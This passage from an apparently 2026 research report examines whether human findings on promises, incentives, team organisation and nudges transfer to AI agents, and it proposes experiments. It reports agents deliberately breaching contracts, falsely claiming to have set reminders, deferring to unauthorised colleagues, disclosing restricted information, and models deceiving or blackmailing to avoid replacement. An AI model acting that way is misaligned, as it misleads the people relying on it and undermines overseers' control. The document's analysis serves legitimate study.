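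On boards where one agent could reach the goal alone, automatic contracts raised the weaker agent's average score by 68 per cent but made no significant difference to the stronger one's. A principal whose agent is in the stronger position would therefore have little reason to sign.

The study does not show that signing a contract makes agents more trustworthy, because the program gave them no chance to break it. The study also used chips, which a program can move. In ContractSim, a program could pay the caterer on time, but it could not cook the meals. Wyse and colleagues tested six models, all older than those in ContractSim, and paired each only with a copy of itself, so agents from different companies might do better or worse together.

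### Four ways a promise can fail

CT-Bench counts agents that fail to keep an agreement because they have no chips left together with agents that would rather keep their chips. People also fail to keep promises for different reasons, and we excuse some more readily than others. Suppose a purchasing agent tells a warehouse agent that parts will arrive by Friday, but they don't. The table gives four possible explanations.

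| Failure | What went wrong | What the operator would find |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The agent could not order the parts in time | No suitable tool, or not enough money or stock |
| Forgetting | The agent was able to order the parts but lost track of the promise | A promise that nobody cancelled, and no order |
| Deference | Someone with no right to cancel the order told the agent to drop it | A cancellation that nobody checked with the warehouse |
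| Deliberate breach | The agent remembered the promise and could have kept it, but did something more profitable | A choice to spend the money elsewhere |

Most breaches in ContractSim were deliberate, but Gemini's failures as a caterer were mainly due to inability, because poor planning left it without the ingredients or cash it needed. Breaches caused by misreading a contract don't fit any of the four categories. The agent thinks it is keeping its word, and the remedy is clearer drafting.

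### Promises an agent cannot carry out

A chat assistant that replies "I'll remind you tomorrow" may have no way to do so, because many assistants run only when the user writes to them. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, define an empty commitment as a promise of later action that nothing in the agent's tools or software can carry out. The agent may lack the right tool, such as one for sending an email it has promised. It may not be running when the time comes. Or it may promise that somebody else will act, for instance that a colleague will call back. Burgess treats this last kind as the basic mistake in systems of agents, because an agent can promise only its own behaviour.

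People also make promises they can't keep, but they usually know whether they will be around tomorrow. A model's prompt rarely specifies whether its harness will keep it running long enough to do what it promised.

Tang and colleagues gave models 293 requests that invite such promises, such as requests to remember an allergy or report when a test finishes. Four small models, given no tools and no information about their situation, failed in 45.9 per cent of their replies. They made an empty commitment in 37.2 per cent, and in a further 8.7 per cent they claimed to have done something they had not, such as setting a reminder. The failure rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was only 4.4 per cent, mostly because it explained that it could not do what the user asked.

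The same GPT model judged all the replies, including its own, so its low failure rate needs independent confirmation. The judging system tended to report too many failures for the small models, but when Tang and colleagues allowed for this, at least 31.5 per cent of the replies still failed.

The simplest of the three remedies they compared was to state in the prompt what the agent could and could not do after the conversation. This lowered the small models' failure rate to 25 per cent when they had no tools. It made no difference when they had a scheduling tool, because they could already keep the promise but sometimes didn't use the tool.

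A stricter prompt told the models never to promise a later action they hadn't scheduled. When the models had no tools, this prompt cut failures by about 41 percentage points. When they had a scheduler, it cut failures by only about 4 points and made the models refuse 9 per cent more of the requests they could have fulfilled.

The third remedy was to check each reply before the user saw it and have the model rewrite any false promise. This cut failures by about 42 points without tools and 12 points with a scheduler, and it caused few extra refusals in the scheduler test. But it only made the replies honest, so a user who wanted a reminder still didn't get one.

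When an agent makes a promise, its operator can immediately check whether the agent has the tools to keep it, but can detect a deliberate breach only later.

### Forgotten promises and unauthorised cancellations

A promise can also fail because the agent loses track of it or lets the wrong person cancel it. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested for both failures in simulated team chats. In a typical case, Alice asks an assistant to book a room once an agenda is final, and the assistant agrees. Other conversations follow, and in some versions somebody cancels the booking. Later, an automatic notice announces that the agenda is final.

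Normally, only the person who received a promise can release the one who made it. The assistant should therefore book the room unless Alice, or somebody she has chosen to decide for her, has called it off. A colleague can't call it off just because he works on the same team. Whether Alice's manager can depends on the company's rules.

Even when nobody cancelled, models often failed to act, at rates from 8 per cent for two small models to 64 per cent for Llama 3.1-8B. Some of these failures were not due to forgetting. One of the six kinds of task asked the assistant to post an announcement without supplying the text, and some models asked for the text instead of posting. This probably explains all of GPT-6.1 Sol's failures, which occurred in 17 per cent of cases, or about one in six.

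Some models instead failed to act on the cancellation. After Alice herself cancelled, a small Qwen model still booked the room in 69 per cent of runs. It typically acknowledged her message, then made the booking a few turns later when the notice arrived. So an agent can lose track of an agreement within a single conversation, as well as when its harness fails to pass on a record.

Larger models seldom made this mistake, but they deferred too readily to colleagues. When a colleague with no authority told them to drop the promise, a larger Qwen model did so in 89 per cent of runs and GPT-6.1 Sol in 83 per cent, mostly without asking Alice. When Alice had cancelled and a colleague then said to go ahead after all, five of the six models usually obeyed the colleague, while GPT-6.1 Sol usually did not.

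This resembles sycophancy, but Wei and colleagues did not compare models before and after post-training, so we don't know whether training on approval causes it. The speaker's rank also mattered when the message was only a hint. GPT-6.1 Sol dropped the promise after 86 per cent of hints from Alice's manager and 22 per cent of those from a colleague. When a bot sent the cancellation, the model almost always asked Alice first. Agents may therefore defer less to one another than to people, though the study tested only simple automatic notices, not conversations with other agents.

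When the prompt included a paragraph explaining who could cancel a request, the larger models mostly stopped deferring and began to check with Alice. The larger Qwen model handled 63 per cent of cases correctly, up from 35 per cent, and GPT-6.1 Sol handled 81 per cent correctly, up from 50 per cent.

The same paragraph did not prevent forgetting. The small Qwen model still booked the room after Alice had cancelled in 75 per cent of runs. With the paragraph, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna carried out 49 per cent of the promises that the right person had cancelled, up from 21 per cent. Having the agent record its promises in a ledger, along with whether each still stood, stopped the error in four of the five models tested with it. GPT-6 Luna handled 83 per cent of cases correctly with both the ledger and the paragraph, compared with 49 per cent with the paragraph alone.

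### Matching the remedy to the failure

Guilt, reputation and the prospect of future business mainly deter people from breaking promises they remember and are able to keep. They may also make people more careful, since someone who dreads letting a friend down will write the date in her diary. An agent without a scheduler can't take this kind of precaution, so warning it about lost business would not help it send a reminder.

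Remedies for agents also depend on the cause of the breach. A ledger would not have stopped GPT-5.6 Sol from withholding the last payment, because the model already had the contract in front of it. In ContractSim, advice to plan ahead and consider several outcomes had no significant effect on breach without the prohibition. To guard against deliberate breach, an operator can forbid it in the prompt, have a program make the payments, or arrange the contract so that neither side has much to gain from breaching at the end.

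Remedies can also conflict. An agent that follows a strict rule against breaking agreements may refuse a cancellation from the person entitled to make it. The rule should therefore specify who can release the agent, and the agent needs a reliable record of whether that person has done so.

An operator who finds that an agent broke a promise should first check whether the agent could have kept it, then whether the promise and any cancellation were recorded, and then who gave the last instruction. These checks need only the agent's configuration and its log. To decide whether the breach was deliberate, the operator must also judge why the agent acted, and should read its instructions before blaming its character.

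## Which lessons about organisations survive when the members are agents?

To get work done, firms pay people for results, divide tasks between them and, if they are well run, make it easy to report problems. Designers now build teams of agents along similar lines, with supervisors, specialists and reviewers. Whether this helps depends on which human traits each practice relies on.

### Paying for effort that nobody can see

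Suppose a firm asks a salesman to win a contract. His chance of winning is 0.8 if he works hard and 0.4 if he doesn't, and he would want 10 to make up for the hard work. The firm can see whether he wins but not how hard he tries, so on a fixed salary he has no financial reason to try hard. A bonus of b for winning gives him one if

0.8b − 10 ≥ 0.4b.

The bonus must therefore be at least 10/(0.8 − 0.4), or 25. In general, it must be at least the cost of the effort divided by the rise in the chance of success.

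With a bonus of 25, the firm pays 20 on average for effort that costs the salesman only 10. If the contract is worth V to the firm, the bonus is worth offering only if 0.8V − 20 is more than 0.4V, so V must exceed 50. A firm that could watch him work could pay him 10 for trying hard, which would be worthwhile whenever V exceeded 25.

Economists call this moral hazard: one party takes an action the other cannot see. It is one form of the principal–agent problem, which arises when someone delegates work to a party with different goals and better information. Another form is adverse selection, in which one party conceals what it knew before the deal, as when a seller hides a used car's faults.

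*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues that the same problem arises when a supervising agent hands out tasks to other agents and combines their reports. The supervisor does not see everything the other agents have read, and it cannot interpret their internal calculations. This does harm mainly when the agents' goals differ. As evidence that an agent's goals can diverge from its principal's, Rauba and colleagues cite tests in which models deceived people or resorted to blackmail to avoid replacement. Tomašev and colleagues are more cautious. They think most current agents have no hidden agenda, though a badly chosen training reward can also lead an agent away from what its principal wants.

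One of the three objections that Rauba and colleagues answer is that even people do not reliably maximise their own gains, so there is little reason to assume that language models do. They reply that the assumption is a useful simplification, and that it suits AI agents better than people because developers train the agents to optimise an objective. But a model trained with rewards does not necessarily weigh rewards when it acts. For example, when Claude Opus 5 acted as a customer in ContractSim, it usually kept the contract, although breaking it would have paid better.

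Rauba and colleagues argue that an information gap could remain even if better technology let one AI system observe everything another does, because the internal calculations would still be hard to interpret and monitoring is expensive. This is convincing. A harness can record every message and tool call, which no employer can do with staff, but a supervisor that read the whole record would process nearly as much text as all the other agents together, so delegation would save little.

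Rauba and colleagues give a weaker reply to the last objection, that incentive schemes may not work on agents. They point out that a designer can restrict what agents can do, or reward them for doing what the principal wants. Restrictions do carry over to agents, because a harness can block a payment whatever the agent's goals are. But a reward scheme needs something the agent will act to obtain, and they don't say what that would be.

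### What corresponds to pay and effort

Promising AI agents money in a prompt does not seem to improve their performance. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and counting the zeros in a grid. The prompt either offered $0.50 for each correct answer or stated that there was no payment. The models got 68.6 per cent of answers right with the offer and 68.1 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

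Many recent models vary how long they reason before they answer, and Belotti and colleagues set this to "high" wherever they could. Their conclusion that models have no effort to adjust, because each query sets off a fixed process, therefore goes too far. Xian and colleagues also cite earlier work in which offering a tip influenced models, so the wording of an offer may matter in some tasks even though a model cannot spend the money.

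The amount of computing an agent uses is a better counterpart of effort. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) analyses a contract in which the provider privately chooses a model and how much text it may generate, and receives a share of the result's value. Suppose a cheaper model costs the provider 2 to run and produces a result worth 40, while a better one costs 14 and produces a result worth 100. The better model adds 60 to the value and 12 to the cost, so the provider gains by switching to it only if its share is more than 20 per cent. In simulations, learning programs that adjusted their choices according to what had earned the most came close to the theory's predictions.

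A firm that runs its own agents can simply set the amount of reasoning, which no employer can do with a salesman. Hidden effort becomes a problem again when the firm rents an agent from a provider that could secretly substitute a cheaper model. A share of the value can motivate the provider because it is a business.

Models can also reason about pay without being motivated by it. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) summarises an experiment by Kirshner and colleagues in which some models played employers and others played workers who chose how much costly effort to make. The employers preferred enforceable incentive contracts to arrangements based on trust, and longer deliberation brought the models' choices closer to the theory's predictions. But a model that makes sensible choices for an imaginary worker may not write better code when someone offers it a bonus.

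The rewards developers use in training are something like pay. Suppose a developer gives b points for each correct answer and deducts 10 for long reasoning. If long reasoning raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.4 to 0.8, training reinforces it only if b is more than 25, as with the salesman. The formula therefore still works as a rule for designing training. But training produces a habit, so the finished agent will go on reasoning at length when nobody is giving it points.

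### Hierarchy and the cost of coordination

Dividing work makes people more productive because they improve with practice, lose less time switching between tasks and need to learn only part of the job. It also creates work, because they have to keep one another informed. If everyone in a group of n talks to everyone else, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 45 in a group of ten. If one of the ten manages the rest and deals with each of them separately, there are only nine pairs. But a manager can supervise only so many people, a limit known as the span of control.

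Much of this reasoning does not apply to agents. Copies of one model have the same skills, and a new prompt switches an agent from planning to accounting at once. Agents can still save time by working in parallel, and they can handle more material together because each has its own context window. Communication still has a cost, which *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures in tokens, the words and fragments of words that models process and providers charge for.

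If agents can change roles so easily, a designer may not need to assign roles at all. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) tested this in more than 20,000 runs, using eight models and teams of 4 to 256 agents. The table shows Dochkina's first comparison of four ways to organise a team, each with eight agents built on GPT-4.1-mini. Another model scored the results from 0.25 to 1.

| Method | How the agents divide the work | Quality |
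|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent assigns roles, and the others work at the same time | 0.640 |
| Sequential | Agents work in a fixed order, read all the work finished so far, and choose a role or sit out | 0.724 |
| Broadcast | All agents announce the role they intend to take, then make a final choice | 0.510 |
| Shared | All agents choose at once, knowing only who did what in earlier tasks | 0.503 |

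In a later test with 16 agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the sequential method scored 0.875 and the coordinator 0.767. The gap was similar with two other models. Dochkina concludes that designers should give agents a mission and a protocol instead of fixed roles.

Her results offer less support for self-organisation than this suggests. The winning method still imposed a fixed order, and the method with the most autonomy did worst. The sequential agents could also read one another's finished work, while the coordinator's team worked in parallel and could not. This extra information might explain the whole difference. A researcher could test this by having a coordinator assign roles to agents that then work in sequence.

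The scores are uncertain too. The judge, GPT-5.4 in the later test, rated each solution from 1 to 4 for accuracy, completeness, coherence and practical usefulness, and no person checked its ratings. Dochkina acknowledges that model judges may rate longer answers higher and that she used synthetic tasks.

Autonomy did not help every model. In a different free-form arrangement, Claude scored slightly higher when it chose its own roles (0.594 against 0.574), while the open model GLM-5 scored lower (0.519 against 0.574). Dochkina infers that weaker models need fixed roles. But GLM-5 also did better with the sequential method than with a coordinator, so a weaker model may be able to choose roles well if it can see what others have already done.

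Larger teams did not produce better work. Quality on simple tasks was 0.964 with 64 agents and 0.967 with 256, and about 45 per cent of the agents in the largest team did not take part.

### When a team does better than one agent

Dochkina compared teams only with each other, which leaves open whether a single agent would have done as well. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They gave the single agents and the teams the same tools and prompts and a similar total number of steps.

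Teams did much better at financial analysis, where single agents scored 35 per cent on average and teams with a coordinator scored 63 per cent. One agent could search regulatory filings while others looked into different parts of the question. Teams did worse on a planning task set in Minecraft, where single agents scored 57 per cent and the various teams scored between 17 and 35 per cent. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the stone in place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the stock and a third to craft, but only the third was needed because the lookup was instant and every agent could see the stock.

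Adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. But on everyday office tasks, where single agents scored 63 per cent, teams whose members talked directly to one another scored 66 per cent. The models tested date from 2025. Newer models succeed alone more than 45 per cent of the time on more tasks, so if the pattern still holds, fewer tasks will benefit from a team.

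Kim and colleagues report that mistakes multiplied 17.2 times in teams whose members worked separately and 4.4 times in teams with a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures. The teams failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's rate.

Like the debate experiments, many studies allow the single agent only one answer, which favours the team. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examined nine studies using a fairer comparison. Teams had beaten a single answer in 123 cases, but in 53 of these they did no better than a single agent given several attempts. On average, teams scored 4.2 percentage points below single agents with several attempts or a matched budget.

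One of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues, shows that the apparent advantage of debate comes from collecting several answers. A single answer was right 67.0 per cent of the time, a simple vote on five agents' first answers 74.7 per cent, and a debate between those agents 71.5 per cent. Voting on five answers raised accuracy by nearly 8 points, and the discussion then lowered it by about 3.

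Discussion is also more expensive than it looks, because each agent has to read what the others wrote. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates how many independent answers would use as many tokens as a debate between K agents over T rounds:

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r,

where r is the share of tokens in a single attempt that the answer takes up, as opposed to the question. If r is one half, a debate between five agents over two rounds costs as much as 10 + 20 × 0.5 = 20 independent answers.

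He also proves a limit on what discussion can add. Let Y be the correct answer, S the evidence that every agent has, X₁ to X_K the evidence that only one agent has, and H the record of the conversation. I(Y; H | S) measures how much the conversation reveals about the answer to someone who already knows S. Then

if I(Y; X₁, …, X_K | S) = 0, I(Y; H | S) = 0.

If the agents' private evidence adds nothing to what they all know, their messages can't add anything either. The agents may still benefit from the extra calculation they do while talking, but a single agent could do that calculation too.

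Private evidence makes discussion worthwhile only if the agents share it. Psychologists test whether groups share evidence by using hidden profiles, tasks in which the facts everyone has favour a poor option and the facts that would reveal the best one are scattered among the members. Human groups often choose badly because they spend their time discussing what they all know. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment with one model, agents that debated a hidden profile did worse than random guessing among the four options.

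*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) found a similar loss when two agents each held part of a problem that one agent could solve alone. The loss arose as they worked out what each knew, asked for what was missing, combined it and solved the problem. Some agents invented facts that neither had stated. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) summarises a study by Cemri and colleagues of seven popular systems for building teams of agents. The teams often did little better than a single agent. Their failures included vague roles, lost context and stopping too early, and better prompts alone did not fix them.

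A team is therefore most promising when the work splits into separate parts or the material is too much for one context window, and when something checks the parts before combining them. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) compares such teams to networks of computers, which also have problems when one member is slow or two hold conflicting versions of the same data. Engineers deal with these problems in networks without using theories of motivation.

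### Speaking up without fear of punishment

In 1999 the management researcher Amy Edmondson reported a study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company. Teams learned more when they had psychological safety, a shared belief that members can admit mistakes or disagree without punishment. The explanation assumes that people have something to lose by speaking up. A nurse who questions a dose ordered by a surgeon may face ridicule or a bad reference, so a surgeon who welcomes questions makes speaking up easier.

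An agent cannot lose its job for speaking up the way a nurse can, but it may still keep quiet. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "authority gradient" from aviation, where a large difference in rank can stop a junior pilot from challenging a captain. They suggest that sycophancy and a habit of following instructions could stop an agent from challenging a request from a person or another agent. If a mistaken order passes along a chain of agents, each may carry it out because nothing in it is plainly forbidden.

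Agents may also overlook a danger because reporting it is nobody's job. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) reports that agents which behaved safely alone were less safe in teams, largely because each kept to its own part and none looked after the safety of the whole system. Psychologists call a similar pattern in people diffusion of responsibility. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have a coordinator write down the safety requirements. This works by telling an agent what its job is, so it does not depend on courage or guilt.

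Reassurance might help agents too, but for a different reason than it helps people. A prompt that promises not to hold mistakes against an agent also implies that the operator wants them reported. To test this explanation, a researcher could compare the promise with a plain instruction to report mistakes and with neutral text of the same length. If the plain instruction worked just as well, there would be no need to suppose that the promise had removed a fear.

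The effects of threats are also worth testing. Anthropic's blackmail experiment suggests that learning it will be replaced can change what an agent does, whether or not it feels afraid. If an operator writes "agents that make errors will be replaced", agents may report fewer errors without making fewer.

One large experiment comes close to these questions but does not separate them. In *Workerville*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on six models on 210 office tasks under 16 sets of working conditions. They varied how the supervisor treated the agent, what its peers encouraged and what its memory contained. Agents disclosed information without permission in 16.5 per cent of cases when none of the three was negative, 60.1 per cent when two were and 50.3 per cent when all three were. Luo and colleagues compare these results with research on employees who harm their employer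 after abusive treatment.

But the negative supervisor also told the agent to act before getting approval, disclose restricted material or carry out risky operations. An agent that complied may have been following these instructions rather than reacting to how it was treated. To separate the two effects, the researchers would need a rude supervisor who insisted on every check and a polite one who asked the agent to skip them. Luo and colleagues caution that the mechanisms in people and agents are not the same.

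Other tests measure whether an agent can make it safe for a colleague to speak. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), a team is choosing a restaurant for lunch, and one member has a severe shellfish allergy. A scripted colleague knows that one restaurant's kitchen was contaminated the night before, but he goes quiet after someone publicly corrects a small mistake he made. He shares what he knows only if the agent acknowledges the mistake and makes it safe for him to speak. Claude Opus 5.5 failed both tries. This skill matters in teams that include people, but failing to reassure a colleague does not show that the agent itself would stay silent.

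### Organisational principles that suit machines

Xian and colleagues argue that designers should adopt "machine-compatible" principles instead of copying a company's structure. They draw on organisations that do dangerous work with very few accidents. These organisations look for early signs of failure, distrust simple explanations, watch what is happening on the front line, prepare to recover from errors and defer to expertise over rank.

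Xian and colleagues suggest turning organisational attitudes into features that developers can build into agents that write code. Concern about failure would become a training reward that depends mainly on whether the whole program runs. Distrust of simple explanations would become a rule that the agent must run a change before saving it. Several agents would examine the most important parts of the code. These proposals are untested.

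Lessons about organisations are easiest to apply to agents when they deal with limited information or too much work. Agents make mistakes, have limited context windows and lose details when they summarise, so they too need clear handovers and checks on finished work. Bonuses, promotion and job security are harder to apply, because they work by giving people something to gain or lose. A designer who copies them needs evidence that the agent's behaviour depends on the reward or threat.

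Many organisational practices deal with both information and motivation. A manager, for example, passes on information and makes sure that nobody is slacking. A team of agents may need a coordinator for the information, but the operator can directly set how much the agents reason and check the results. People find it hard to defer to expertise partly because senior staff dislike giving way to juniors. Agents in Batra and colleagues' experiment already gave a source's record more weight than its status, so a designer mainly has to supply accurate records of which agent is good at what.

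Hospitals and airlines often review accidents without blaming anyone, so that staff will admit what they did. With agents, the harness can log every action, so investigators do not need an admission. But the agent will not remember the review, so someone must change its prompt, tools or training.

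## How should a claimed transfer be tested?

Suppose an online marketplace wants buying agents to pay invoices even though nobody will enforce payment. People often keep promises they have made in public, so the marketplace has each agent post a pledge on a board that all traders can read. The share of invoices paid rises from 40 to 70 per cent.

The pledges work, but the marketplace's operators don't know why. The agents may treat having pledged as a reason to pay. They may read the pledge as an order, or try to please whoever asked for it. Or reading any text about paying may make them more likely to write a payment next. The cause matters for the design. If the agents are following an order, the operators could drop the board and add one line to the agents' instructions. If any text about paying has the same effect, a dishonest seller could fill its messages with such text and collect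 money that nobody owes.

### From a human finding to a prediction

A tester should first state the human mechanism precisely enough that an experiment could prove it wrong. For example, Vanberg's trust game suggests that making a promise gives people a reason to keep it that they would not have if someone else had made it. A public pledge also puts the promiser's reputation at risk, which is a separate mechanism, so the tester keeps the audience the same throughout to study the promise alone.

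The next step is to list the conditions the mechanism requires. The agent must have made the pledge itself, the pledge must be in its prompt when the invoice arrives, and keeping the money must be both possible and profitable. If the harness has removed the pledge from the prompt by then, an unpaid invoice is not evidence about commitment.

Some human experiments also depend on conditions so ordinary that nobody lists them, such as a varied group of respondents. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, ran seven classic psychology experiments on language models, including one on the false consensus effect, in which people overestimate how many others share their preferences. Bose had a model state a preference and estimate how many others shared it, then compared the estimate with the answers from other runs of the same model. Repeated runs of one model do not provide varied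 respondents. They agreed with one another far more than people do, so the model appeared to underestimate agreement by 3.8 to 18.5 percentage points.

The tester then looks for a prediction that rival explanations do not share. For the pledge, five conditions are enough to separate most of the explanations. When the goods arrive, the harness starts a new conversation containing the agreement, the invoice and one other text.

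| Condition | Further text in the prompt |
|---|---|
| No pledge | None |
| Own pledge | A pledge to pay, which the agent wrote earlier and the board lists under its name |
| Neutral text | A post of the same length by the agent, describing the goods |
| Someone else's pledge | The same pledge, which the board lists as written for the agent by a clerk |
| Rule | The same content, worded as an instruction |

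The clerk must have no authority over the agent, because the agent might reasonably take a pledge written by its principal as an order. The tester runs every condition with and without an instruction to maximise profit, which makes ten combinations.

The next table shows what simple versions of four explanations predict for each text, compared with no pledge. The entries are illustrative and do not come from data. None of the explanations predicts that neutral text will raise payment, so if it does, the extra text has an effect of its own.

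| Explanation | Own pledge | Someone else's pledge | Rule | With the profit instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment: the agent's own word gives it a reason to pay | Raises payment | Little effect | No prediction | Own pledge still raises payment |
| Obedience: the agent follows instructions | Raises payment if it reads like an order | Same as own pledge | Raises payment most | Pledges lose their effect, but the rule keeps much of its own |
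| Text continuation: text about paying makes payment likelier | Raises payment | Same as own pledge | Same as own pledge | All three texts still raise payment |
| Sycophancy: the agent does what its user seems to hope for | Raises payment if the user seems to want it | Same as own pledge | Similar to own pledge | All three texts lose most of their effect |

Commitment is the only explanation in the table under which it matters who wrote the pledge. Suppose agents without the profit instruction pay 40 per cent of the time with no pledge, 42 per cent with neutral text, 65 per cent with a pledge written by the clerk and 70 per cent with their own. Their own pledge raises the rate by 30 points compared with no pledge, but the clerk's raises it by 25. Only 5 points depend on authorship, compared with about 20 in Vanberg's experiment on people.

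Even a large difference would leave one other explanation, which is that the model is imitating stories. In human writing, characters keep their own promises more often than promises made by strangers, so a model that continues such stories would also favour its own pledge. The explanation might not matter to the operator of a marketplace, as long as the invoices get paid. But an agent that imitates stories may be less reliable in deals unlike any that people have written about, so the tester should repeat the experiment with deals of that kind.

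### Changing one thing and checking that it changed

The experiment is informative only if the conditions differ in the way the tester intends. In an ordinary conversation, the agent's own pledge would appear as an earlier message from the agent, and the clerk's pledge would appear as text from outside. Since a message's position and type can strongly affect whether a model follows it, the harness shows both pledges as entries on the same board and changes only the author's name. The rule should appear in the same place.

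Changing one sentence of a prompt can still alter what the model infers about the rest of the situation. According to *AI Behavioral Science*, Gui and Toubia found that when a model was told a product's price was high, it also inferred that competitors' prices were high. Similarly, a pledge might suggest to the agent that the seller is a regular partner, so that it pays to protect future business. *AI Behavioral Science* recommends asking the model, under each version of the prompt, what it infers about the details that were meant to stay the same. The tester should ask separate copies of the agent, because a question about future business could itself affect the payment. If the answers differ between versions, the tester can state in every prompt that the two firms will not deal again.

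Researchers can also ask separate copies who wrote the pledge, to check whether they registered the change. If half the agents in the clerk condition say they wrote it themselves, similar payment rates across conditions are no evidence against commitment.

The test must also leave room for an effect. In one of Bose's experiments, another party either did the agent a favour or did not, then made a burdensome request. A model told to be warm and cooperative always complied, and a model told to be sceptical almost never did, so the favour could make no difference. Similarly, if agents pay 98 per cent of invoices without a pledge, a pledge can add at most 2 percentage points. The tester should first adjust the amount owed until agents pay about half the time without a pledge.

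Refusals can distort a comparison too. Bose asked a model to divide points between members of two arbitrary groups, one of them its own. In one version of the task, the model refused 24 per cent of the time when it had no assigned personality and about 2 per cent when it had one, so the remaining answers in the two conditions had been filtered differently. Bose nearly missed this because the software failed to recognise the curly apostrophes in refusals and counted those replies as unreadable. A pledge experiment should report refusals and unreadable replies for each condition.

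### When equal scores hide different behaviour

In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) gave eight models a game that other researchers had used with people. Players choose among baskets of prizes and can spend points to see what a basket contains. In some rounds, the game nudges players by offering one basket as a default. We cannot tell why an agent spends points just from how often it does so, because different causes can produce the same behaviour.

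When offered a default, people took it about 88 per cent of the time and earned around 175 points. Claude 3 Haiku almost always took it and earned about 180, which is not reliably different. The model's good score depended on the default. When the researchers removed it, people earned 161 points and the model earned 148, slightly less than the 150 expected from choosing at random.

In their 2026 position paper, Cherep and colleagues use such cases to argue that researchers should test agents' behaviour as well as their success. They describe what a behavioural test T has to achieve. If agents A and B differ in the property of interest φ, the test must give different results even when their scores are equal:

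if φ(A) ≠ φ(B), then T(A) ≠ T(B).

One way to test a claimed transfer is to disturb the environment. In work by Raffin and colleagues on simulated walking robots, a simple rhythmic controller that ignored its sensors was competitive with controllers that had learned to walk. When the sensors became noisy, the learned controllers did much worse and the simple one kept working.

In the pledge experiment, φ is the reason an agent pays, and T is the pattern of payments across the ten combinations. The condition is hard to meet here because obedience and sycophancy predict clearly different results only when the agent receives both the rule and the profit instruction, so the experiment might fail to tell them apart. Cherep and colleagues accept that an ordinary score is enough when it identifies what the tester cares about. For example, a marketplace operator who only wants to know whether this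 month's pledges raised payments could measure just the payment rate.

### What nudge experiments show about mechanism

Later experiments tested nudges in more realistic settings. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports the shopping experiment mentioned earlier, which added lines such as "This product is a best seller!" to web pages. Agents built on 17 models chose between two products, and 30 people faced the same choices.

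When the products could differ in price and rating, a nudge shifted people's choices by 9.9 percentage points and shifted the choices of eight of the 17 models by more. When the researchers matched the products' prices and ratings, a nudge shifted GPT-4o's choices by 62 points, but they had no human results for matched products. The evidence on nudges therefore does not support their conclusion that agents were more susceptible than people on every dimension, though agents were often much more sensitive than people to ratings and prices.

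These results also cast doubt on whether the usual explanation of nudges applies to agents. People have limited time and attention, so they take shortcuts such as trusting a best-seller label. Agents respond to the same label without those limits, or at least without the human form of them. Cherep, Ma and colleagues suggest that training data and rewards cause this response, but their experiment did not vary either one.

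Other researchers have derived predictions from dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic human thinking from slow reflection. A preselected default should work mainly through automatic thinking, whereas information about what other shoppers buy should work more through reflection. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) tested these predictions in a simulated grocery shop with six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On average, switching from no reasoning to extensive reasoning made the agents less sensitive to defaults and more sensitive to information about other shoppers.

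Kaltenpoth, Bösch and Halimeh (2026), in *Nudging Decision Models*, checked that the change in reasoning had taken effect by confirming that it improved results on a problem that requires reflection. They then tested three models that choose between options without writing text. These models took the default in at least 97.5 per cent of choices and the product with social information in 75 to 96 per cent, compared with 47 to 49 per cent without a nudge.

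Both results fit the theory, though Halimeh and colleagues claim only that the behaviour is similar. Another explanation is that a reasoning model writes out arguments for its choice, and "Most customers buy this" gives it an argument while a pre-ticked box does not. A tester could compare a bare default with one that gives a reason. If more reasoning weakened the effect of the bare default and strengthened that of the explained one, the presence of an argument would matter more than the type of nudge.

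### Does the behaviour come from the model or its setting?

A designer who has found a pledge effect will want to know whether to expect it elsewhere, and what to change if it disappears. Zhang, Zhang and Sun (2026) propose a rule for this in *A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior*. They divide the sources of behaviour into two layers. The foundational layer includes the model's architecture, memory, attention and internal representations, which determine what the agent can do. The modulation layer includes the agent's role, goals, interactions and rules, which shape what it does in a particular setting.

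Their rule is that a pattern that persists across roles, prompts and goals probably comes from the foundational layer, and a pattern that shifts with them probably comes from the modulation layer. To apply it, the tester could run the pledge experiment with the agent as a buyer, a charity's treasurer and a landlord, reword the prompts, and add or remove the profit instruction. If an agent's own pledge raised payment every time, the cause would probably lie in the model, and changing the behaviour might require retraining. If the effect appeared in only one role, the designer should check that role's instructions first.

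The framework is conceptual, and its rule can misidentify the source of a pattern, because a pattern may shift with the prompt due to something about the model. Bose gave three models a version of Asch's line-judging task in which scripted peers all chose the wrong line. When the prompt didn't mention Asch, none of the models conformed. When it called the task a replication of the Asch experiment, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B conformed 83 per cent of the time, while the two Llama models still almost never did. Under the rule, gpt-oss-120B's behaviour came from the setting because it shifted with the setting. But the same change hardly affected the Llama models, so the model mattered just as much.

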